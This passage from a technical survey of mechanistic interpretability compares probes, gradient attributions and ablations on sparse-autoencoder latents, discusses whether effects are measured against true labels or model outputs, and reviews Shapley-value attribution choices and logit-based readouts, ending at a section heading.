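Guo and colleagues give one small example of each term. The table also includes the actual effect of the whole edit, averaged over the inputs.

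| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change ρ | Attribution α | Actual effect | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | o = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | e = −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe gives the actual effect, and the attribution is twice as large. The attribution is calculated as if the output kept falling at the rate it had at x = 2, but the curve flattens as x approaches zero. An exact value of α therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction of a full ablation, and its predictions have to be tested in language models.

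### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents with 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The output they measured was the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly pick up differences between answers.

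They chose candidates using FDFI, a feature-importance method that tries to account for correlations among latents. When they steered these latents at the final token, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients could by itself produce small ratios, so they simulated the case where the true coefficient equalled the attribution. The typical simulated median was between 6.7% and 22.6%, and all 20,000 simulated medians for each model were above the observed one.

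For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. This was close to guaranteed, because taking a small step is a way of measuring the gradient. Ablating single latents was a harder test. Among the ablations that had any effect, the probe predicted the right sign for only 17% to 35%, compared with 91% to 97% for the gradient.

The probe's figure is worse than guessing mainly because of how it was scored. The probe read only the final token, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. They also tried probes that read an average over all prompt positions. These predicted no change for at most 2% of the latents, but their predictions still disagreed in sign with the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents and were typically about 3 to 18 times too large. Reading the right positions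 helps, but it doesn't make a probe reliable for predicting the effect of an ablation.

For example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task, and ablating the first-ranked one changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large, so this latent had been lowering the probability of the answer. The gradient came close to predicting both changes. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their main results, using a rule that only allowed tasks where the gradient's choices had beaten FDFI's, so it doesn't show how often FDFI's ranking differs from the latents' actual effects.

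A broader comparison used sets of up to ten latents, chosen by different rules and ablated together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, probe coefficient or a rank test. On Gemma 2 9B, the average effect was 2.17 standard deviations of the log-probability for attribution and 0.03 for probe coefficients. The attribution sets also had larger effects than those chosen by class-mean difference in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, though the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The comparison shows which latents move the answer most, but a larger effect isn't always more useful.

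Gradient-based attribution can also be inaccurate. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI's latents by five times their maximum activity, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the latents. They studied only one layer in each model, so the error could well differ elsewhere.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A probe can also differ from a good intervention because it can combine thousands of activations. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by 1 on average and leaves the second alone. Both activations also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.9. The best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ = (1, 0) is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class, so its weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second activation contains no information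 about the concept by itself, but subtracting it cancels noise that the two activations share. Steering along the probe's weights therefore lowers the second activation, even though the concept doesn't change it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large λ gives the class-mean difference. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strength of each direction was set so that all had the same effect on predictions for neutral text, which stopped a direction from winning just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the class-mean difference than probing did. The direction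 that steered best was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the class-mean difference by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched.

Probes that detect a concept equally well can also differ in their effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe refitted to the same activations before normalisation was just as accurate but had half the causal effect. In the same experiments, pushing along a refusal direction changed whether the model refused. Pushing along a direction for correct answers did not give comparable control, and pushing forwards or backwards had similar effects.

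Tiwari and colleagues analyzed a probe that detects truth in Gemma 2 9B, using a task that instructed the model to answer falsely. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12% of the top latents were on both lists. Ablating 16 latents from both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The difference was much smaller in a stricter test that chose latents on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, where the shared latents flipped 12.2% and the probe-only latents 8.5%. The probe-only latents still flipped far more answers than random ones.

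Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Probes could read the relevant variable almost perfectly by the first point, after 1,000 steps. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect of steering along the probe's direction was indistinguishable from that of steering in a random direction. Steering along the probe's direction made answers worse in four of the others and better in one. The models' own answers improved slowly during training. The largest model's score for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

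These results support the claim that features become readable before they become causal, but only for the direction that a probe reads. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the class-mean difference would have been a fairer choice for steering and might have worked earlier. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about when steering would begin to work, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on another family of models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

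Sometimes a probe's direction does steer the model. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) describes probes for relations such as where objects are in a scene. Pushing activations one way along these directions made the correct word more likely, and pushing them the other way made it less likely. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. How much a feature that tracks the output also drives it therefore has to be tested for each feature.

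### Latents that look right

A latent that responds to the right texts may still be responding to something incidental in them. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Following common practice, they chose the 100 latents whose activity differed most, relative to its spread, between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. For each latent, they then took a few words that strongly activated it, such as "wait" or "therefore", and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. Depending on the setting, this made 45% to 90% of the latents significantly more active, including those with only small increases. In the settings they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of the latents showed large increases.

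For 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted words, a language model guessed what the latent detected and wrote counterexamples. These included ordinary text that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. The test was strict, since a latent had to respond to reasoning in any wording and the language model had up to ten rounds to find failures. The experiment rules out single latents that track reasoning cleanly, but reasoning could still be represented across many latents. Ma and colleagues suggest that training favours verbal cues because it penalises activity. Representing one cue that recurs in every reasoning text adds little to the penalty, while representing the many ways those texts differ adds much more.

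They also steered the top three latents in one model, at twice their maximum activity. None improved accuracy on either of two sets of hard questions, and one lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6% on the harder science questions. Steering this strongly may simply have disrupted the model, so this part of the study provides little evidence about what the latents normally do.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal used a common test of recovery, which counts a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction matches it with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 recovered features were causally inert, meaning that the matching latent never fired when the feature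 was present, so ablating it did nothing. A well-trained SAE had 2 inert features, and in a published SAE for GPT-2, 1 of 7 recovered concepts was inert. The poorly trained SAE is an extreme case, and seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

The well-trained SAE has inert latents because the toy model sometimes stores two features in exactly opposite directions. A single decoder direction then matches both features if we ignore the sign, but the latent can only be positive, so it activates for only one of them. Steering against the latent's direction still produces the other feature. In five such pairs, Bal found latents that had an ablation effect of exactly zero but steered a feature strongly and specifically. Researchers who call a feature inert therefore need to specify which intervention they mean.

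In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether latents with clear meanings are also good for steering, as many researchers hope. They measured interpretability by whether a language model could describe a latent and then predict where it would fire. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it is weaker evidence about which latents to choose within one.

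The way to find latents that steer well seems to be to measure their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent an input score, for how well its activity matches the words associated with it, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on the generated text. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best method for steering. When Wang, Hu and colleagues selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the next-word probabilities, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

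### Stating the assumptions, and using correlations well

A quantity is identified when the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The effect of steering in the two-prompt example above is not identified. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should address identification openly, as is usual in econometrics. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect and list its assumptions. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

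One assumption behind activation patching is that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway. One assumption behind SAEs is that the latents are the network's own units, not the product of one of many possible decompositions. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

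In one audit, none of ten hand-picked, well-known papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. In a second audit, of 30 papers, the two coders saw only basic details and abstracts, so they could hardly have found such a section. The case for disclosing these assumptions rests more on the logic of causal claims than on these counts.

Measuring how ablating a latent changes a model's output requires very few assumptions, because we can run the experiment, but claiming that the model reasons by means of that latent requires many more. For a claimed effect, Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the attribution on new prompts with its uncertainty, the three terms of the gap, and how much of the edit lies outside the observed directions. The last item is useful when a claim rests on correlations, but matters much less once someone has run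 the intervention.

Correlations remain useful for finding candidate features and working out what they might represent. An attribution can show that a latent changes the answer, but researchers still need to see which inputs activate it before they can say what it means. Some uses don't require a causal effect. A probe that detects deception can help monitor a model even if ablating its direction changes nothing, provided the probe keeps working on new inputs.

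Researchers can also make better shortlists without intervening on every feature. Tiwari and colleagues found that choosing latents by their activity as well as their alignment with the probe raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. In Guo and colleagues' study, FDFI selected 756 pairings of latent and task. In 213 of these, the latent never fired at the final token, yet ablating it had a non-negligible estimated effect. A search limited to latents active at that token would have missed them.

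## True label, model output or error: what the effect is measured on

After altering a hidden feature, a researcher has to decide what to measure. Most experiments described so far recorded the network's output, such as a logit or whether a chatbot refused. Others recorded accuracy or loss, which also depend on the correct answer. The same ablation can look harmful by one measure and helpful by the other, but people easily confuse the two when they speak loosely of a feature's effect on "the prediction", or even on "the label".

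### The label, the output and the loss

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the network's output and ℓ(Ŷ, Y) the loss that compares them. If the network computes a hidden feature h from an input x, the causal graph is

x → h → Ŷ → ℓ(Ŷ, Y) ← Y

An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second. Setting h to a new value can change Ŷ and, through Ŷ, the loss. It can't change Y, because no chain of arrows leads from h to Y. In the notation for interventions,

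P(Y | x, do(h = v)) = P(Y | x) for every value v

Suppose a network reads chest scans, and Y is whether the patient has a tumour. Zeroing a neuron may change the network's answer, but the patient has the tumour either way. (Once a system is in use, its predictions can affect later events, for example if a bank's forecast leads it to refuse a loan. In a test set, the labels already exist when the network runs.)

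The graph leaves out the relation between x and Y because it varies from case to case. A tumour causes a shadow on the scan, so in that case the label causes the input. When annotators write down what they see in photographs, the input causes the label. Some inputs and labels share a cause. In all of these cases, h has no influence on Y.

Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, made the distinction explicit by adding the prediction Ŷ to the causal graph as a variable separate from the true label Y. Every input to the model becomes a direct cause of Ŷ, whatever its relation to Y, so an effect of Y can be a cause of Ŷ. If a disease raises the heart rate and a model diagnoses the disease from the heart rate, the graph contains Y → heart rate → Ŷ. A drug that slows the heart would change the diagnosis without curing the disease. Blöbaum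 and Shimizu point out that if none of the other variables causes Y, interventions on the model's inputs can change Ŷ but not Y.

The opposite mistake is to use the causal graph of the world to decide which inputs affect the model's prediction. Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In their ordinary causal graph of the four variables, the prescription has no effect on the symptom. Changing it can still change the prediction, because the prescription is one of the model's inputs.

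A hidden feature's causal effect on the label, taken literally, is always zero. Someone who uses the phrase may mean that altering the feature changes the loss, or that whatever the feature represents, such as a dog's face in a photograph, causes the label in the world. An ablation can test the claim about the loss, but the claim about the world needs other evidence.

### One ablation, two opposite signs

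In the toy network, ablating c on input 2 lowers the logit z from 1 to −1, which switches the answer from class 1 to the correct class 0. Cross-entropy, the loss introduced earlier, can use either class as the reference answer. It is ln(1 + eᶻ) if the reference is class 0 and ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) if it is class 1.

| Input 2 | c intact | c ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Loss against the true label, class 0 | 1.313 | 0.313 | −1 |
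| Loss against the network's original answer, class 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | +1 |

The network gives a wrong answer because of c, so it is correct to describe c both as essential to the network's answer and as harmful when judged by the true label.

The numbers mirror each other because ln(1 + eᶻ) rises with z while ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) falls. With two classes, if the network was originally wrong, any change to the logit raises one loss and lowers the other. If it was right, its original answer is the true label, so the two losses are identical. The choice between these targets therefore matters only for inputs the network got wrong. The averages over a data set will usually be close for a network that is right 99% of the time, but may be very different for one that is right 60% of the time.

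With more than two classes, an ablation can also change the answer without affecting the loss against the label. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to classes A, B and C, and the true label is B. If an ablation changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the network switches from one wrong answer to another. Its loss against the label stays at 1.61, while its loss against its original answer rises from 0.51 to 1.61. A researcher who recorded only the label loss would miss the feature that caused the original error.

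*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) describes components in real language models that resemble c. A model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, and the researchers gave it examples with false labels. They identified attention heads that attend to the false labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these heads reduced the model's tendency to follow the false examples, while removing random heads barely improved accuracy and sometimes widened the gap between prompts with true and false examples. The heads are harmful when their effect is measured against the correct answers, but removing them would count as damage if the effect were measured against the labels in the prompt, which they help the model copy.

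### Predicting an error and causing it

A researcher can also try to explain the loss itself. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE latents in GPT-2 small that were more active when the model got an answer wrong. They used 300 sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink, and the model predicted the right name in 79.7% of them.

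Of the 24,576 latents in the SAE, latent 17,491 best separated failures from successes. Its average activity was 10.28 on sentences where the model failed and 0.18 on the others, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations. An automatic label described it as a latent for cryptographic keys. In these sentences, it was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys", and on 7.5% of those with any of the seven other objects.

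Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution at every position in the sentence. Accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two), and accuracy on the other sentences didn't change. If the word "keys" caused the errors by activating an irrelevant concept that interfered with choosing the name, the ablation should have restored the right answers.

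They offer several explanations. The damage may already have happened by layer 8, where they made the edit, so that the latent only detects the word. Several latents may also jointly cause the failure, so removing one would not be enough. The choice of latent also depended on the random seed used to generate the sentences. When they generated new sets with four other seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of the sentences with "the keys", but a different latent ranked first in each set.

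This experiment measured the effect on accuracy, which changes only if a wrong answer becomes right or a right one becomes wrong. The ablation might have moved much of the probability towards the correct name without making it the top choice, or replaced one wrong answer with another. The result is good evidence that removing this latent alone doesn't repair the errors, but it doesn't show that the latent has no effect on the output. Recording the probability of both names before and after the ablation would have helped to show whether it does.

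### A list of targets

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 methods that score a model's features by removing them in *Explaining by Removing*. They found that every method combines a way of removing features, a model behaviour to record and a way of summarising the results. Most methods score inputs, such as pixels, but the paper's list of behaviours applies equally well to hidden features.

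Let F(x_S) be the model's output on input x when only the features in the set S are available. For hidden features, this means ablating every feature outside S. The table gives each target's formula and its value on the toy network with c intact and with c set to zero. Targets that concern one input use input 2, and targets that average over a data set use inputs 1 and 2 in equal proportion.

| Target | Formula | c intact | c ablated |
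|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F(x_S) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Loss against the label | −ℓ(F(x_S), y) | −1.313 | −0.313 |
| Mean loss over possible labels | −E[ℓ(F(x_S), Y) \| X = x] | −1.013 | −0.613 |
| Loss against the label, whole data set | −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)] | −0.681 | −0.181 |
| Loss against own output | −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)) | 0 | −0.462 |
| Loss against own output, whole data set | −E[ℓ(F(X_S), F(X))] | 0 | −0.231 |

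Because of the minus signs, a higher value means a better match. For the comparison with the network's own output, ℓ is the KL divergence.

The mean loss over possible labels is useful when the right answer is uncertain. The values in the table are for a case where 30% of annotators would put input 2 in class 1 and 70% in class 0. Ablating c then lowers the mean loss by 0.4. If the percentages were reversed, ablating c would raise it by 0.4. A score based on a single annotator's label could have either sign, depending on the annotator.

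All six targets are calculated from the same outputs, F(x_S). Anyone who saves these outputs during an ablation experiment and has the labels can calculate the other targets later with almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to report only one.

Averaging the change in label loss over a data set can hide effects on single inputs. If a feature raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero, even though it affects every answer. The divergence from the network's own output doesn't cancel, because it is never negative. But for the same reason it can't distinguish a feature that improves predictions from one that worsens them. Using the network's own output as the reference can also make an analysis circular, depending on how the researcher chose the features.

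Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave the target open and call it the quantity of interest. They split a network into an early part h, which turns an input x into activations z, and a late part g, which turns z into the chosen quantity. The influence of activation j is its average gradient

χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

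where P specifies the inputs of interest, such as one picture or all pictures of cats. For a picture of a sports car, the network's score for "sports car" was a suitable quantity for finding out why it gave that answer. The most influential units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which many cars share. When Leino and colleagues instead used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard top.

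A score for one class is an output-based target if the researcher picks the class the network chose, but a label-based target if the researcher picks the correct class. The log-probability of the correct answer is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Guo and colleagues recorded this log-probability when they compared probes with gradients, so their target was label-based even though it looks like a model output.

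Another experiment by Leino and colleagues combined the two kinds of target. They ranked the units in one layer by their average influence on a class's score over pictures of that class, kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence, and set the rest to zero. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaws, up from 14% for the full network, and 95% of pelicans, up from 65%, with no false alarms in either case. They chose the number of units that gave the best results, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, many of the units they removed seem to have made the full network worse at recognising these classes.

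The right target depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who wants to know which features cause a chatbot to give dangerous advice should use the model's output as the target, whether or not the advice matches an answer key. A researcher who wants to know which parts of a network make it accurate, for example to remove the rest and save compute, should use the loss against the label. Neither target is enough to discover what causes the label itself.

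### When a useful feature is not a cause of the label

A hypothetical network for recognising dogs has only one hidden feature, which detects grass, and it outputs "dog" whenever that feature is active. In each of two data sets, half of the photographs show dogs and half show other animals. In the first data set, 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other animals are on grass. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the other animals are on grass. The table shows what happens when we set the grass feature to zero, so that the network never outputs "dog".

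| | Grass goes with dogs | Grass is unrelated to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the feature | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy without the feature | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that change | 50% | 50% |
| Labels that would change if we edited the grass in the photographs | 0% | 0% |

The effect on the output is the same in both data sets because the network is the same. The effect on accuracy falls from 40 percentage points to zero because grass and dogs are no longer correlated. Grass has no effect on whether an animal is a dog, so the only information a label-based target adds about the world is how useful the feature is on a particular set of examples.

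The dog and grass come from Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, who wanted a formal way to tell a genuine feature from a spurious one. They treat the feature Z that a representation captures as a possible cause of the label Y. Y(Z = z) is the label that an image would have had if its feature had been z. They then define

probability of sufficiency = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

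probability of necessity = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among images that have neither. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog produces the label "dog", while adding grass doesn't. The probability of necessity is how often removing the feature would remove the label, among images that have both. A feature that requires both a dog's face and four legs scores low on necessity, because a picture of a dog with one leg edited out still shows a dog.

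The two can be combined into the probability that the label responds in both directions:

P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y and Y(Z = z) = y) = P(Z = z, Y = y) · necessity + P(Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y) · sufficiency

An ideal feature for a dog's face is present in every picture with a dog and absent from all the others, so its necessity, its sufficiency and the sum are all 1, while for grass all three are 0.

These definitions resemble the restoring and corrupting tests of activation patching, but the intervention is different. Wang and Jordan make a feature present or absent by changing the image's pixels, while keeping the picture's underlying design fixed. The label is then whatever an annotator would call the edited image. To measure the effect on Ŷ, we would show the same edited image to the network. Patching a grass neuron leaves the image unchanged, so it can only reveal an effect on Ŷ.

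In practice, nobody can look up the labels of images that don't exist. Wang and Jordan therefore derive a lower bound on the combined probability:

P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Even this is hard to estimate from existing images, because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the data don't determine what the label would be elsewhere. For much the same reason, correlations between activations and outputs don't determine the effect of editing an activation. But we can run the network on an edited activation, whereas finding Y for an edited photograph requires another annotator.

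Wang and Jordan also assume that annotators assign the label by looking at the image. This assumption matters because whether a feature can represent a cause of the label depends on what the label records. If Y is a radiologist's written diagnosis, erasing a shadow from the scan could change the diagnosis, so the shadow can be a cause of Y. If Y is whether the patient has a tumour, editing the scan cannot change Y, so every feature of the scan has a probability of necessity and sufficiency of zero, even one that predicts the tumour perfectly.

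A further problem with using recognisable features instead of pixels is that they can be confounded with the model's predictions, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) note in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. Even if a network uses only faces, grass might be associated with the answer "dog" because dogs and grass tend to appear together. Their method learns a causal graph that allows for hidden common causes, to separate the features that influence the prediction from those that are only correlated with it.

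### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who score input features have had a long argument about whether a score should describe the model or the data. It began with a technical question about Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which we could add them. The calculation needs the model's output when only some features are known, so the researcher has to fill in the others. There are two common ways of doing so:

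interventional: E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

observational: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version fills in values from the data set regardless of the known features, while the observational version fills in values that normally occur with those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal: both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. The observational method gives each input 0.25 credit, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The interventional method gives 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Janzing and colleagues argue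 that the second result is right because the aim is to explain an algorithm's output. For that, they argue, we need to know only that the inputs cause the output, not what the causal relations are in the outside world.

On the other side, Covert and colleagues argue that only the observational version is consistent with the rules of probability when features are missing. The observational version also gives scores a meaning in terms of information. Another common objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible combinations, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1 in the example. A model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data, just as a network may when patching produces abnormal activations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both versions, including the observational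 version's need for an additional model of how the features are related.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. Their example of being true to the model is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what the bank's model reacted to. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and replaced the top ones with their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. But this was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is

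φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when feature i moves from xᵢ to its average μᵢ. The experiment shows what the score means more than it shows which score is better. Nor does it show that an applicant who changed these features would be any less likely to default.

To test which method was truer to the data, Chen and colleagues used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. The observational method ranked the 40 genes higher than the interventional method did. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, which may include the real causes. The observational method shares credit among the group, which gives a biologist better candidates for further experiments but doesn't show which gene is the cause. The interventional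 method worked about as well once Chen and colleagues trained a model that spread its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

A third example uses a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational method attributed part of the predictions to body mass index, although the model never received it. If we want to know what the model uses, this is an error. But if a bank has removed a protected attribute such as ethnicity from its data, the same behaviour can help reveal that other features are standing in for it.

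Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "intervention". Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution scores are associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which seems to contradict Janzing and colleagues. Both positions are reasonable, but for different interventions. We can test how a model responds to a different blood pressure value without any theory of medicine, but we need one to predict the effect of changing a patient's actual blood pressure, because other measurements that the model reads may change too. Researchers studying hidden features edit the activation directly, which is like typing in a different number. An ablation is therefore true to the model, whereas a probe trained to predict the label is true to the data.

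### Several ways to be irrelevant

The distinction between model and data is still too coarse for some purposes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give several definitions of what it means for a feature to have no importance. These definitions lead to different conclusions about feature c of the toy network when the two inputs are the whole data set.

| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Is c irrelevant? |
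|---|---|---|
| Marginal | c and the label are independent | No, c predicts the label perfectly |
| Conditional | c adds no information about the label once we know a and b | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best predictor without c is as good as the best with it | Yes |
| Functional | The network's output never depends on c | No, raising c by 1 adds 2 to the logit |
| Causal | Setting c never changes the label | Yes |

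The marginal and functional results both show that c matters, but for opposite reasons. In the data, c is on exactly when the label is 0, while the network uses c as evidence for class 1, so removing c improves the network's accuracy.

Raskutti and colleagues also prove when some of these definitions coincide. For instance, functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the response is an exact and smooth enough function of the features, and the other features never determine the one in question. A network's output is an exact function of its hidden features, but the last condition often fails because those features duplicate one another. In the toy data, a and b determine c, so knowing c adds nothing about the output, even though the network uses c.

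Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if someone assigns the feature's values at random. Resample ablation does roughly this inside a network, so any association between the feature and the output in those runs reflects a causal effect. The randomly assigned values would have no association with the true label, as the causal graph implies.

Fairness standards also differ in whether they depend on the true label. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, so we can check it without true labels. Equalised odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome, so checking it does require labels. A hidden feature that encodes sex could affect whether a model meets one standard but not whether it meets the other.

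Risk-based irrelevance allows a new predictor to make up for the missing feature, whereas ablation leaves the rest of the network as it was. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) uses simulated data to compare a feature's importance for a fitted model with its importance in the population. The two were similar when the model suited the process that generated the data, but they could differ considerably when a linear model was fitted that didn't suit it. A poorly trained network may likewise depend on a feature that carries little information about the label and make no use of one that carries a lot.

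## Which number to read from the output

A language model's output is a list of tens of thousands of logits, one for each token it could produce next. Researchers have to reduce this list to a single number, the readout, whether they compare the output with the true label or with the model's own answer. The choice of readout can change which of two features appears to matter more, even within the same run.

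### Six common readouts

Let z_k be the logit of token k and p_k its probability. Let y be the answer of interest and w one chosen alternative. In the last row, p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the intervention.

| Readout | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_y | Ignores competing answers |
| Log-probability | ln p_y = z_y − ln Σ_k e^(z_k) | Flattens as p_y approaches 1 |
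| Probability | p_y = e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k) | Flattens near both 0 and 1 |
| Logit difference | z_y − z_w | Ignores all answers except y and w |
| Accuracy | 1 if z_y is the largest logit, otherwise 0 | Changes only when the top answer changes |
| KL divergence | Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / p′_k) | Has no sign |

A single logit has no natural zero. If an intervention adds 1 to every logit, z_y rises by 1 but the probabilities don't change. Conversely, another logit can rise enough to change the model's answer while z_y stays the same.

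The probability and log-probability of an answer also depend on the scores of rival answers, but how much a feature changes them depends on the model's starting prediction. For example, if y and w are the only possible answers and a feature always adds 2 to y's logit lead over w, the change in y's probability or log-probability depends on how large that lead was before.

| Lead before and after | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
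|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 2 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The feature does the same thing in every row, but its effect on the probability is about 30 times as large in the middle row as in the other two. Accuracy changes only in the middle row. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when many components each contribute a little, measuring accuracy can make the one that pushes the answer over the threshold look solely responsible. They show this in GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As they patched different layers, the rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, while its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly.

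KL divergence covers the whole output, including tokens that have nothing to do with the question. It doesn't distinguish helpful features from harmful ones, which can be an advantage when the goal is to reproduce a model as it is. Some attention heads consistently work against the correct answer, so a proposed circuit that leaves them out can have a better logit difference than the full model. KL divergence counts that improvement as a departure from the original. For the related task of swapping whole layers to build models of intermediate size, *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) reports more consistent results from choosing layers by KL divergence than by perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) or cosine similarity.

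### Two features in opposite orders

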